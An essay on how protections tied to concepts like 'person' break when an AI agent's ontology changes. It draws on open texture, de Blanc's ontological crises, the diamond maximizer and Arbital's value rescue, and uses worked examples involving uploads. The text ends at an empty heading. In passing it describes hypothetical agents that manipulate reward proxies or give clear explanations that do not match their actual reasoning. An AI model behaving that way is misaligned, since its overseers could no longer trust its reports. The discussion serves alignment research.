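# How protections for persons, bodies and choices fare when those concepts are redefined

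## Why a protection depends on the concepts it is written in

A protective rule forbids certain ways of treating certain things. Examples include homicide law, the rules on medical consent, and the instructions that developers give an AI system about what it must never do to people. Nobody who writes such a rule can list every individual and every act in advance, so the writers use general words and rely on whoever applies the rule to recognise the cases. This dependence is near the centre of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account of law. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) argued that lawmakers have to refer to classes of persons, acts and things, and that this works only because large numbers of people can recognise members of those classes without further help.

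An *ontology* is the set of things and properties a mind uses to describe the world. Del Rivo (2024) notes in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* that a mind might think in terms of atoms, classical physics, quantum mechanics or "everyday medium size objects" such as tables and people. A mind can have more than one ontology, as humans do. A *protected category* is a concept, such as person, body or choice, that decides what a protective rule covers. The *extension* of a concept is all the things it applies to. The extension of "person" includes every living adult but not chairs.

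A simple protective rule might read *do not end a person's life, alter a person's body or replace a person's choice*. This is cruder than any real statute. Surgeons alter bodies with their patients' consent, and parents overrule small children, so a usable version would need exceptions. But its form is common, and Hart explained why a flat prohibition works for killing but not for careless driving. The care a driver should take varies so much with the circumstances that courts apply a loose standard and fill it in case by case. With killing, very few circumstances change anyone's view of how much the act matters, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe. Legislators can therefore write "do not kill" rather than "show due respect for human life" while prejudging very little.

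That explanation holds only if killing is easy to identify and matters in nearly the same way each time. Both have been roughly true of human beings so far, apart from familiar disputes about the beginning and end of life.

### Ana

Ana is an invented woman who goes through four changes.

1. Surgeons put an implant in her brain to treat severe depression. It monitors her brain activity and sends a pulse when the activity looks wrong. On some mornings she decides to go to work just after a pulse that she did not feel.
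2. Over several years, doctors replace her neurons a few at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. She notices no difference and keeps her friends. At the end none of the original neurons remain.
3. A clinic scans her brain in full detail and starts an *upload*, a running computer emulation of a particular person's brain. The upload remembers Ana's childhood and takes itself to be Ana. The clinic then starts two copies of it. In one version of the story the scan destroys the brain, and in another Ana gets up from the table and goes home.
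4. One of these successors links itself to an artificial mind so closely that the two share memories and reach decisions together. Nobody can tell whether one mind or two remain, and the linked minds cannot tell either.

Before the first operation, the sample rule applies clearly to Ana. Afterward, most of it still does, but the clause on choice becomes less clear. The pulse may have replaced her choice to stay in bed, or it may have restored a choice that the depression was blocking. The clause on the body becomes unclear next. If the artificial neurons are part of Ana's body, a technician who swaps one without asking her has broken the rule. If they are equipment, the swap is maintenance, and the clause doesn't protect the parts that keep her thinking.

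At the third stage, it becomes unclear whether switching off one copy ends a person's life when two others with nearly the same memories keep running. At the fourth, cutting the link might end a life, give someone back her own choices, or possibly do both. Theories of personal identity offer answers to some of these questions, but they disagree, so drafters cannot simply write one of them into the rule.

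### Two ways the rule can lose its grip

Suppose first that Ana has had no surgery or other change, but the mind applying the rule has learned a better science and no longer describes the world in terms of persons and bodies. Perhaps it tracks physical fields or flows of information, and nothing in its description corresponds neatly to Ana. The rule refers to a person, but the new description contains no persons. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave a small example. An agent has the goal of keeping a region at a set temperature, which it understands through the motion of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic and may not appear. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent may still want very much to pursue its goal, but find nothing in its new model that the goal refers to.

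A protection can also become unclear when people's concepts stay the same but the case is new. A nurse who shares everyone else's concepts is in the clinic at Ana's third stage. She can describe the scene accurately in ordinary words: a computer is running a program that has Ana's memories, and somebody wants to turn off the power. But her word "person" does not settle whether the rule forbids this. Hospitals have already faced this kind of case. Ventilators sustained patients who had lost brain stem activity and could not breathe for themselves. These patients were dead by those two tests but alive by the test of a beating heart. *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* (Halsband, 2025) describes how this left clinicians and relatives unsure how to act.

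Fixing the first failure means translating the protection from the old description into the new one, while fixing the second requires a decision that nobody has yet made. Learning more about the world can cause the first failure and often won't help resolve the second.

In neither case is anyone hunting for loopholes. An owner who argues that only organisms are persons in order to save on electricity has a motive for one reading and will keep looking until an argument for it turns up. The nurse wants to comply but cannot tell what the rule requires. A rough test for distinguishing the two problems is whether the doubt would survive if the person applying the rule had nothing to gain from either answer. In practice they mix, since evaders look first for unclear words. But penalties and monitoring, which work against evasion, would not help the nurse. Philosophers of language have studied her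 kind of problem, an honest failure of meaning, rather than evasion.

### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle who moved to Oxford in 1939, described the nurse's kind of problem in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". His German phrase for it meant the porosity of concepts. William Kneale suggested the English term *open texture*, as Ogleznev (2022) recounts in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*. Waismann was arguing against the view that one can translate a statement about a physical object into statements about sense experience. In his example, you see a cat in the next room, and later it grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. The way people have used the word "cat" doesn't determine whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

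In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define a predicate P as having open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P holds of *a*.

Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague, and a more accurate rule can remove or at least reduce the vagueness. Shapiro and Roberts, for example, suggest agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. People once defined gold by its spectrum. That definition already looks precise, but a substance might turn up that passed every chemical test for gold and also emitted a new kind of radiation. Chemists could then add a clause about radiation, but they could not have known beforehand that they would need that clause. Waismann called definitions of such terms "always corrigible or emendable". A longer definition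 of "person" would therefore help with the vague parts of the sample rule, such as how much brain activity a living patient must have, but it would give no assurance about Ana, because its writers would have to foresee a case like hers.

Anthony Quinton, quoted in Bix's *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (1991), offers one explanation for these gaps. The tests people use for applying a word are met, in practice, only when certain other conditions also hold, and those conditions are not part of the tests. Simon Blackburn's example is "mother". For most of history, the woman who produced the ovum also carried the child and usually raised it. Once technology separated these roles, the meaning of the word did not settle which woman was the real mother. "Person" seems similar. In nearly every human so far, one living organism has had one stream of memory and one centre of decision,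 so nobody had to say which of these the word referred to, but Ana's stages separate them.

Waismann compared language with law. Every legal system has gaps, he wrote, which people notice and fill only when events expose them. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, carried the idea into legal theory with a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and aeroplanes. General words have a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Somebody has to take responsibility for deciding the cases in the penumbra, because logic does not dictate the answer.

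In the 1961 book, Hart traced the difficulty to two human handicaps. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so their aims are incomplete too. When they banned vehicles, they decided that quiet in the park was worth excluding cars. They never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so a judge has no hidden intention about the toy car to recover. The incomplete aim seems the more serious handicap for the sample rule. Whoever first forbade killing had decided that a life outweighs the killer's convenience, but not whether one of three near-identical copies has the claim that a single Ana had.

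Hart objected to fixing a concept's meaning once and for all. He argued that a lawmaker who picks out some features of the plain case and makes them decisive everywhere gains predictability by settling questions "in advance, but also in the dark". Defining a person as a living human organism, for example, would immediately and certainly exclude the upload, and that result might be monstrous.

Bix warns against treating the two accounts as one. Waismann was thinking of wild hypothetical cases and making a point about language. Hart was thinking of everyday borderline cases and, on Bix's reading, mainly giving a policy argument for leaving judges some discretion. Ana's case starts as Hart's kind and ends as Waismann's. But technology moves the line between the two kinds. For example, a child with separate genetic and gestational mothers was once only hypothetical.

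Hart's critic Lon Fuller thought the problem extended beyond the penumbra. He imagined a truck in perfect working order that serves as a memorial in the park. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer 2008) explains that, for Fuller, nobody could know whether the rule covered the truck without consulting the rule's purpose, even though a truck is a vehicle in ordinary talk. If so, purpose might also guide the nurse. It plausibly helps at Ana's second stage, since most reasons for not killing her apply just as well when her neurons are artificial. It helps less with the copies. Keeping an organism alive, keeping a stream of experience going and letting someone carry out her plans are all believable purposes for the rule, but they lead to different answers, and each leaves some cases unsettled.

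A different reply is that some words have more definite meanings than their users realise. On a view that goes back to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples, and chemists can discover whether a strange substance qualifies. If "person" works in this way, whether the upload is a person is something to discover, and nobody needs to decide it. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they ask how anyone can tell which words are supposed to name natural kinds. "Person" is an awkward candidate because people use it to assign rights and blame as well as to sort organisms, and finding the natural boundary of that use is not obviously a task for any science.

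Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, criticises Waismann for failing to separate points about meaning from points about knowledge, and the nurse needs to separate them too. There may still be a fact about whether the upload feels anything, but one that she has no means of finding out. Even learning that it does feel would not settle whether "person" covers it, because that is a question about the word.

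Speakers can fix a word once they notice that it doesn't settle new cases. Shapiro and Roberts list the options: the community decides the new cases, the word acquires several senses, or people coin new terms such as "gestational mother". This only partly fixes a protection, because the new terms do not determine which woman gets the rights that an older law gave to "the mother".

*Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a gap, where no existing concept suits a new technology, from an overlap, where several do, and a misalignment, where an existing concept only appears to fit, so the problem can go unnoticed. The linked pair at the fourth stage falls into a gap. The upload falls into an overlap because it is arguably both a person and a piece of software. Ana's mornings with the implant may be a misalignment, since "She chose to go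 to work" sounds normal but leaves out the pulse.

### How the two failures combine

Suppose the mind whose ontology contains no persons wants to keep the sample rule and looks for something in its own description to stand in for "person". It can sensibly test each candidate on familiar cases, where the candidate should pick out the people now alive and exclude chairs. Three candidates might pass: a type of self-maintaining organism, a type of information-processing pattern, and a chain of linked memories and plans. In these cases all three pick out the same individuals, including Ana before her first operation, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

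The three candidates lead to different verdicts at the third stage. Under the first, the upload is not a person and anyone may delete it. Under the second, there are three persons in the computer or one person running in three places, depending on how one counts patterns. Under the third, the copies start with a shared past and become more distinct every day, so deleting one might become a greater wrong over time. A mind that adopted any of these candidates on good evidence would have decided Ana's case years before the clinic opened, possibly without noticing there was a decision to make.

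A human supervisor could do little to correct it. She can confirm that a candidate translation classifies today's people correctly, but like the nurse, she can't judge how it classifies the copies, because her own concept doesn't settle whether they are people. The concept has to be translated when the ontology changes, but its open texture leaves no standard for judging the translation in exactly the cases where the candidates differ.

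New cases also lead to new ontologies. Doctors who deal with egg donation think in terms of genetic and gestational mothers, and a society with many uploads would plausibly stop classifying its members with the single word "person". Its citizens would then read the old rule much as the artificial mind does, using concepts that don't include the rule's central term. Ana faces both problems at her fourth stage. If someone asks her whether cutting the link would end her life, she will answer partly in concepts she did not have before the link, and the Ana who could have answered in the old ones may no longer exist.

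## What happens to a goal when an agent's model of the world is replaced

An *ontological shift* is a change in the things and properties an agent uses to describe the world. Most shifts do no harm. Someone who learns that water consists of molecules can still want a glass of water. When a shift does cause an ontological crisis, the agent needs a way to *rebind* its goal, or attach it to the things in the new ontology that will replace the old ones.

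Theorists usually represent a goal as a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every state in the agent's model of the world, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. If a new model has different states, the old function has no numbers for them. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent has this problem, but nobody can write out its two models in full, so de Blanc also studied a much smaller kind of model, for which a computer can search for a translation between the old model and the new one.

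### De Blanc's method

In a *finite-state model*, the world is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states, which the agent never sees directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces a sensor reading. Chance can play a part in both the move and the reading. Two kinds of matrix describe the whole model:

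- A transition matrix T for each action. Each column stands for a current state and lists the probabilities of the states that could come next.
- One output matrix A. Each column stands for a state and lists the probabilities of the possible sensor readings.

De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each state in the new model, O₁, to a probability distribution over states in the old model, O₀. The map runs from new to old because the agent's original utility function, U, is defined only on old states. If φ takes a new state to "warm" with probability 0.7 and to "cold" with probability 0.3, the new state is worth 0.7 times the value of "warm" plus 0.3 times the value of "cold". The new utility function is written U∘φ, which means applying φ and then U.

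De Blanc wants the mapping φ to depend only on the structure of the two models. If they have exactly the same structure, φ should match them up exactly, and if they nearly do, φ should nearly match them up. This matters for a protective rule because the method ignores a programmer's label "person" on a state and uses only how the state responds to actions and what readings it produces.

To find φ, de Blanc also defines a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. Good maps should let either model stand in for the other. For each new state and each action, the test goes like this:

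1. Translate the new state into the old model with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of the action.
3. Translate the prediction back with φ⁻¹.
4. Compare it with what the new model predicts directly.

The same test runs in the opposite direction, and two further comparisons check that the models agree about sensor readings.

The comparisons use the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly one probability distribution Q approximates another distribution P. Its formula is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i)/Q(i)), summed over the possible outcomes. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. If P makes an outcome certain and Q gives it probability one half, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If Q gives it one chance in a hundred, the divergence is about 4.6, and if Q gives it probability zero, the divergence is infinite. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result,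 so De Blanc's choice of order matters: each model's own matrices are the truth, P, and the translated predictions are the approximations, Q.

For two matrices, D adds up the divergences of the columns. The best pair of maps makes this total as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here x runs over the actions. (The printed formula has an extra factor in each sensor term, which makes the matrices impossible to multiply. The version above follows de Blanc's description in words.)

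### The corridor

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and if it tries to walk past an end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that place has utility 1 and the others have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

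De Blanc ran a hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and keeps any small change that lowers the total. It found several local optima, meaning maps that no small change improves. The best result from ten runs was this φ:

| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
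| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end of the new corridor matches the same end of the old one, and the new middle place corresponds about equally to old places 2 and 3. Multiplying the old utilities (0, 0, 0, 1) by this matrix gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent should walk to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, one might also defend stopping one step short, since the corridor is longer than the agent had thought.

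The two models fit together less closely than this answer implies. For example, in the new model, an agent that takes the action "right" from the middle place is certain to arrive at place 4. Going through the old model and back gives place 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end nearly 0.50. De Blanc describes the round trip from the new model to the old one and back as close to recovering the original information, but in his figures the middle place returns to itself with probability 0.276 and is more likely to come back as one of its neighbours. Some loss is unavoidable because the new model has five places and the old one has only four.

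The goal survives because the right end has a sensor reading that no other place shares. If the agent had wanted to stand in old place 2 instead, the same φ would give the new places the values 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, so the middle place would be worth about half as much as the target. That seems harmless in a corridor, but it is harder to know what to make of a translation that counts someone as half a person.

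De Blanc called his method ad hoc and acknowledged that it is too slow for large ontologies. It covers only finite-state models whose sensors and actions stay the same. He left open what to do when sensors or motors change, or when the models are continuous or use different time steps.

Later work on causal models uses a similar test. In *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023) relate a detailed model of a system to a coarser one. They check whether intervening in the detailed model and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening in the coarse model. They measure the mismatch with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is symmetric and never infinite, and try to minimize the worst mismatch. The number of candidate maps grows too quickly to try them all, since four states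 map onto two in 14 ways but ten map onto five in about 5.1 million. They therefore relax the problem so that a program can improve the maps gradually, and they applied this method to data on battery manufacturing from laboratories in France and the UK. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) still states the same requirement, that the order of intervening and translating should not matter.

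This is progress on calculation, but Zennaro and colleagues assume that we already know which variables in one model correspond to which in the other. Two laboratories studying the same batteries can agree on that correspondence, but finding it is most of the problem for an agent that no longer describes the world in terms of persons.

### Alive, dead and uploaded

In an example closer to Ana's case, the agent's old model has two states, alive and dead. It has one sensor, "answers when spoken to", and one action, "stop the heart". A living person answers and a dead one does not, and stopping the heart changes the state from alive to dead. The agent gives alive the value 1 and dead the value 0.

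The agent then learns about uploads, and its new model has four states.

| New state | Answers when spoken to | After "stop the heart" |
|---|---|---|
| Body only | Yes | Neither |
| Body and upload | Yes | Upload only |
| Upload only | Yes | Upload only |
| Neither | No | Neither |

Three of the four seem easy to translate. "Body only" and "body and upload" become "alive", and "neither" becomes "dead", but "upload only" is harder to translate.

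If "upload only" is translated as "alive", the sensor readings match the old model perfectly, because living people answer and the upload answers through a loudspeaker. But the transitions don't match. The old model predicts that stopping a living person's heart leaves them dead, but "upload only" stays the same because there is no heart to stop, and "body and upload" becomes "upload only", which is still alive under this translation.

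If "upload only" is mapped to "dead", every transition fits. Stopping the heart takes "body and upload" from alive to dead, and "upload only" stays dead. But now the sensor readings don't fit, because the upload still answers questions, which a dead person can't do.

Comparing the two translations numerically requires adding a little noise to the models. With probabilities of exactly zero, a single mismatch makes the divergence infinite, so a poor translation gets the same total as a terrible one. So suppose that in both models, attempts to stop a beating heart and sensor readings each go wrong one time in a hundred. A simple one-way test then compares the result of acting in the new model and then translating with the result of translating first and then acting in the old model.

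| "Upload only" becomes | Sensor mismatch | Transition mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | 0 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Dead | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

This test classifies the upload as dead, but the result depends on which sensors the agent has. If it has two more that the upload would satisfy, such as "recognises her daughter" and "remembers her first job", the penalty for classifying the upload as dead rises to 13.5, and alive has the lower total. If a pulse monitor replaces those two, dead again has the lower total, by a wide margin. An engineer who chooses between a microphone and a pulse monitor on price therefore helps decide whether uploads count as living people.

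De Blanc's full criterion gives the opposite answer even with the original sensor and action. With the best return map for each option, the total, which the criterion minimizes, is about 3.8 if "upload only" becomes alive and 7.8 if it becomes dead. The first total is lower because the return map can translate "dead" as "neither" with probability two thirds and "upload only" with probability one third, which reduces the transition errors. The better-scoring pair of maps therefore translates "upload only" as alive but "dead" as possibly "upload only". This pair scores well for prediction but would be unacceptable as a definition of death.

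If "upload only" is translated as "alive" and an upload is running, the value is 1 both before and after the agent stops Ana's heart, so the agent has no reason not to do it. If "upload only" is translated as "dead", erasing an upload whose body is gone doesn't change the value. Both translations count "body and upload" as a single "alive", because the old model has no state for two living people who used to be one.

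De Blanc rejects defining the goal over what the agent senses, even though this would avoid translation because the set of possible sensor readings stays the same when the model changes. People who build an agent usually care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* takes a middle path. It attaches rewards to states that are distinguished by the observable consequences of what the agent could do, whether or not the agent observes them. For example, a donor who pays for malaria prevention may never see the person she saved, but someone could check that the person survived. Rewards of this kind have a meaning in every ontology.

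A drawback of the approach in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* is that two states must have the same reward if no experiment can distinguish them. If nothing the agent could do would reveal whether an upload feels pain, the reward cannot depend on whether it does. Someone must also translate the ordinary rule about persons into this kind of reward, and the paper leaves open how to do this.

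### What can happen without a translation

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that the term "ontology identification problem" covers several problems that need different tools. In some cases the new model is only more detailed. In others the same higher-level state turns out to have several possible physical forms, or the surrounding circumstances change what a concept means. It also helps to sort the cases by what happens to an untranslated goal, which may be undefined, apply to nothing real, or have several candidate extensions.

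A goal can become undefined when the agent's model of the world is replaced. The computer engineer Wei Dai imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model contains everyday objects such as coins and furniture, and its utility function takes a list of those objects as input. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function then receives a list of particles and returns an error, and the robot crashes.

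This is a fairly good way to fail because the owner will notice, but only because the goal that crashed was the robot's whole purpose. A protective rule is usually a limit on some other purpose. Suppose the robot can still follow an instruction to clear the floor, but the check that should stop it from sweeping up the cat returns an error. The outcome then depends on whether the programmers wrote "stop if the check returns an error" or "continue unless the check finds a cat". With the second version, the robot keeps sweeping without the protection.

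**The goal applies to nothing real.** Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because its definition seems crisp. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, measures the amount of diamond by counting carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. It describes an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms, the indivisible kind that physicists believed in before they discovered the nucleus. The agent can measure the amount of diamond in any universe it can imagine.

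The agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses contains nuclei or quantum fields, so it has to explain the results in terms of classical atoms. The simplest explanation left is that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. The agent now tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe it believes exists outside the simulation. It does not care about real diamonds because their carbon is not made of classical atoms.

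The agent would behave in the same way if it could imagine quantum universes but gave them all the same utility. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.999999 to universes where its actions don't affect the score, and one in a million to a universe where they do. The first group adds the same amount to the expected value of every action, so only the one-in-a-million case affects which action the agent chooses. An agent whose goal applies to nothing real may therefore work hard to raise its score in a very unlikely world instead of becoming idle.

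Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, describes an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then works out that there are no souls. Tegmark suggests that any goal based on our present understanding, such as making human life meaningful, could turn out to be undefined in this way. Pärnpuu gives a more ordinary example of what he calls a warrantless goal, in which an agent has instructions to find the sister of someone who has no sister.

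"Sister" keeps its meaning when the search fails, so the agent can report that there is nobody to find. With souls, it is less clear whether the count is zero or the question no longer makes sense. Either result is bad for a protection. If a rule protects beings with an indivisible self, and the agent applying it concludes that no brain contains one, the agent can do anything to anyone without breaking the rule.

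**The old goal could cover different things in the new model.** Once a diamond maximizer knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Arbital points out that the original definition left this question open because it treated carbon atoms as having no parts. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. If someone redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition will include or exclude chimpanzees, even if the writer never considered them.

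An agent told to maximise pleasure over time would have to choose whose clock to use once it learned relativity. A goal might also become ambiguous because the agent's own abilities change. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes an AI system trained to value transparency, which at the time means explaining its reasoning clearly. If the system becomes able to produce clear explanations that do not match its actual reasoning, "transparency" could mean either clear explanation or faithful explanation. The system satisfies the first but may fail the second, and it could not learn from more examples of clear explanations which one its developers wanted.

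This outcome seems the most dangerous of the three for the people a rule is meant to protect. An undefined goal tends to produce errors, and a goal about nothing real often produces strange behaviour. An agent that has adopted one of several candidates behaves normally until it encounters an upload or a group mind, so its supervisors have no reason to look for a problem. Proposals for "rescuing" the utility function give rules for choosing among candidates, and they mostly address this case.

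### How people get by

People have kept their goals through several revolutions in physics, so perhaps a machine could copy how they do it. De Blanc suggested studying this. Wei Dai thinks people mostly do not translate their values at all.

He argues that people ordinarily treat the self, other people and various kinds of inert matter as basic, and think of pain as something like a tag attached to a person. A human can be selfish just by treating the object labelled "self" differently from the other objects. An agent whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

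When people learn physics, they keep this everyday model and the values that go with it, and add rules for when to use the physicists' formulas. An engineer may use quantum mechanics at work and still recognize her son at home without asking which arrangement of particles he is. Dai thinks this is clever because it lets people use new science without deciding which patterns of particles count as pain or as themselves.

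Dai doubts that the habit can survive a world with huge numbers of copied minds, unfamiliar mental architectures, and group minds with no clear boundaries between individuals. A commenter on his essay gave the example of someone who believes in giving everyone's views equal weight. She would have to decide whether a person who makes a thousand copies of herself gets a thousand votes, and how much weight to give two minds that have merged. The commenter suggested that many present-day values assume minds cannot be divided, copied or merged. Dai also thinks it possible that no principled translation exists, because evolution put the human model together piecemeal.

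A more hopeful reply is that people have already handled changes of this size. They learned that brains are made of neurons and still knew what it meant for a friend to be happy. Pärnpuu's example is a devout Christian who loses her faith but keeps helping the poor, now out of ordinary decency. Dai would not consider this much of a crisis, since removing God from an ontology still leaves the self, other people and matter in it.

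Dai's argument seems stronger. Learning about neurons changed what people thought their friends consisted of, but not how many friends they had or where one friend ended and another began. People could keep using the everyday model because the new science didn't change the objects in it, as copying and merging do. At Ana's third stage, her daughter can't set aside the theory and go back to treating her mother as one basic thing, because three Anas may be asking to speak to her.

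People might develop new habits for handling new cases, as they did with egg donation. But those habits would come from argument and experience after the cases appeared, so a programmer has no existing human procedure to copy.

### Can an agent leave its ontology at all?

A more basic objection is that de Blanc's crisis could never happen to an agent of the standard theoretical kind. Such an agent starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for all the hypotheses it will ever consider. If the prior and the utility function share one ontology, evidence can only move probability between hypotheses within that ontology, so the agent never abandons its old concepts. It either grows more and more confused or finds a way to describe its observations in the old terms, and its utility function keeps working throughout.

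The objection is correct about the agents it describes, including the diamond maximizer that believes in classical atoms. Such an agent will never find its goal undefined, but the goal may no longer protect what its designers cared about.

Suppose that every hypothesis available to a guardian agent contains only living bodies, dead bodies and inert matter. Ana's body has died, and her upload, running on a computer, greets the agent through a loudspeaker. The agent can't consider that the computer might be Ana, so it has to find another explanation, perhaps that a living woman is hiding somewhere with a microphone. It may then search the building for her and switch off the computer because the noise makes it hard to listen. The agent has a goal throughout and, judged by its own hypotheses, applies it correctly.

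Builders also have a reason to avoid agents with a fixed ontology. An agent that must explain every discovery in the terms of its first model will predict badly and be less useful, and de Blanc started from the observation that such an agent isn't very powerful. This pushes builders towards systems that can change their concepts, and those systems face the translation problem.

A related criticism in the comments on Arbital's article is that the problem comes largely from the diamond example, which tempts people to write a model of the world by hand and point to the valuable part. On this view, a realistic system would learn from experience what "programmer" or "diamond" refers to. If its model of physics changed, the same learning process could revise its beliefs about what those words refer to along with its other beliefs.

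A learned concept seems likely to survive many changes to an agent's model of the world. A system that learned "diamond" from thousands of stones, photographs and conversations would not lose the concept when it learned about quarks, because the stones would still exist. Concepts would survive best if they matched categories that any good model of the world is likely to contain, which the theory of natural latents tries to identify. According to Arbital, trouble is more likely to come from more efficient ways of representing familiar things than from new physics, but a learning process might cope with many of those as well.

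A learning process can carry over only what its evidence settled, and familiar examples of persons do not settle whether an uploaded mind is one. If the system relearns the word "person" after its ontology changes, it will use those same examples, so the question will remain open. It could ask its programmers, provided it can still identify them in its new model, but their answer would be a new decision rather than something they already knew.

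## Rules for carrying a value into a new description of the world

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a rule for an agent that has to rebind a goal. Learning what things are made of should not, by default, change what anyone cares about. The name echoes "saving the phenomena", the old requirement that a new theory of astronomy must still predict that the Sun rises in the morning. The rule is advice on how to react to a discovery, and people and machines may well react in other ways.

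### Heat and molecular motion

Suppose a species values warmth for its own sake. Its members want the world to be warm, as people want their friends to be happy and not merely seem so. Then their scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. When the members picture particles rushing about, they feel nothing. Some conclude that there is no real heat, only particles that cause a false sensation of it, and they despair.

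The rescue goes like this:

1. The discovery was about what heat consists of. The bathwater is as hot as it was yesterday.
2. Feelings attach to the everyday picture of the world that people are born with. A picture of moving particles would leave them cold even if heat were perfectly real, so the missing feeling is no evidence.
3. If X turns out to consist of Y, then by default Y inherits X's place among the things the species values. Particle motion takes the place of heat.
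4. The feelings may not follow automatically, so the members practise imagining warmth whenever they imagine fast particles.

On this view, "there is no such thing as heat" sounds like physics but contains the value judgement that only things without parts are worth caring about. Physics does not support that judgement. Arbital suggests asking what people would value if they had grown up knowing the physics and nobody had told them to panic about it. They would presumably still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter.

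For the category "person", the default prevents one of the worst outcomes, which is that an agent stops protecting persons because it finds no indivisible self in any brain. The agent would instead conclude that persons have parts, and would keep protecting them. Arbital would treat moral responsibility and free will the same way.

The default helps less with the choice of Y. A person consists of cells, but also of atoms and, on some theories, of a process that the cells carry out. The choice matters at Ana's second stage, when doctors have replaced her neurons with artificial parts. The new parts are unprotected if the protection passes to living cells, but if it passes to the process, they are as much Ana as the old ones were. Arbital concedes that the gap between mind and brain is wider than the gap between heat and vibration, and that people may not yet know the right identity.

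### When one thing turns out to be two

Suppose the species had used one word for the heat of a fireplace and the heat of a chili pepper, and had valued both as warmth. Its scientists then learn that the two have different causes. By default both inherit the old value, so the species now has two kinds of valuable thing. But the discovery might also lead its members to decide that peppers never had what they liked about warmth. Arbital calls this a more complicated rescue, in which it is no longer obvious which lower-level things should inherit the value.

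Ana's third stage has this form in the version where she gets up from the table and goes home. A living organism and a stream of memory used to go together, but now one Ana is at home and another is running at the clinic. The default protects both of them but does not determine how much protection each gets. If each has the full value of the original Ana, an agent that wants more of what it values can get it by copying people. If they share that value equally, killing one of them counts for half as much as killing Ana did before the scan. The heat example offers no guidance, because heat varies continuously, whereas people have so far come only in whole numbers.

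### Why consistency cannot decide

Arbital argues that an agent can't settle such questions by making its values consistent, not even the basic question of whether to keep a value or drop it.

A confused agent feels drawn to warmth, knows that warmth is particle motion, and wants to end the tension between the feeling and the physics. It could erase all its feelings about warmth, or it could come to feel about particle motion as it used to feel about warmth. Either change would leave the agent stable, with no wish to undo it. A desire for consistency therefore gives it no reason to prefer one change to the other.

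The argument for rescue appeals instead to an intuition people have while still confused. Before adopting any theory of value, most people do not want to end up caring about nothing because of a surprising discovery in physics. Arbital acknowledges a loop in this argument, since the "should" in "you should rescue your values" may need rescuing too. It calls the loop self-consistent and relies on the initial intuition to get people to enter it. People are also partly protected because they cannot edit their own feelings. Someone who has convinced herself that warmth is worthless will still enjoy a fire and may change her mind.

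A machine that can rewrite its own values lacks this safeguard. If it drops persons from its goal in response to a new ontology, it has made no error of fact or logic that greater intelligence would expose. Designers who want an agent to rescue its values would have to build in that disposition before the ontology changes.

### Going back past a false theory

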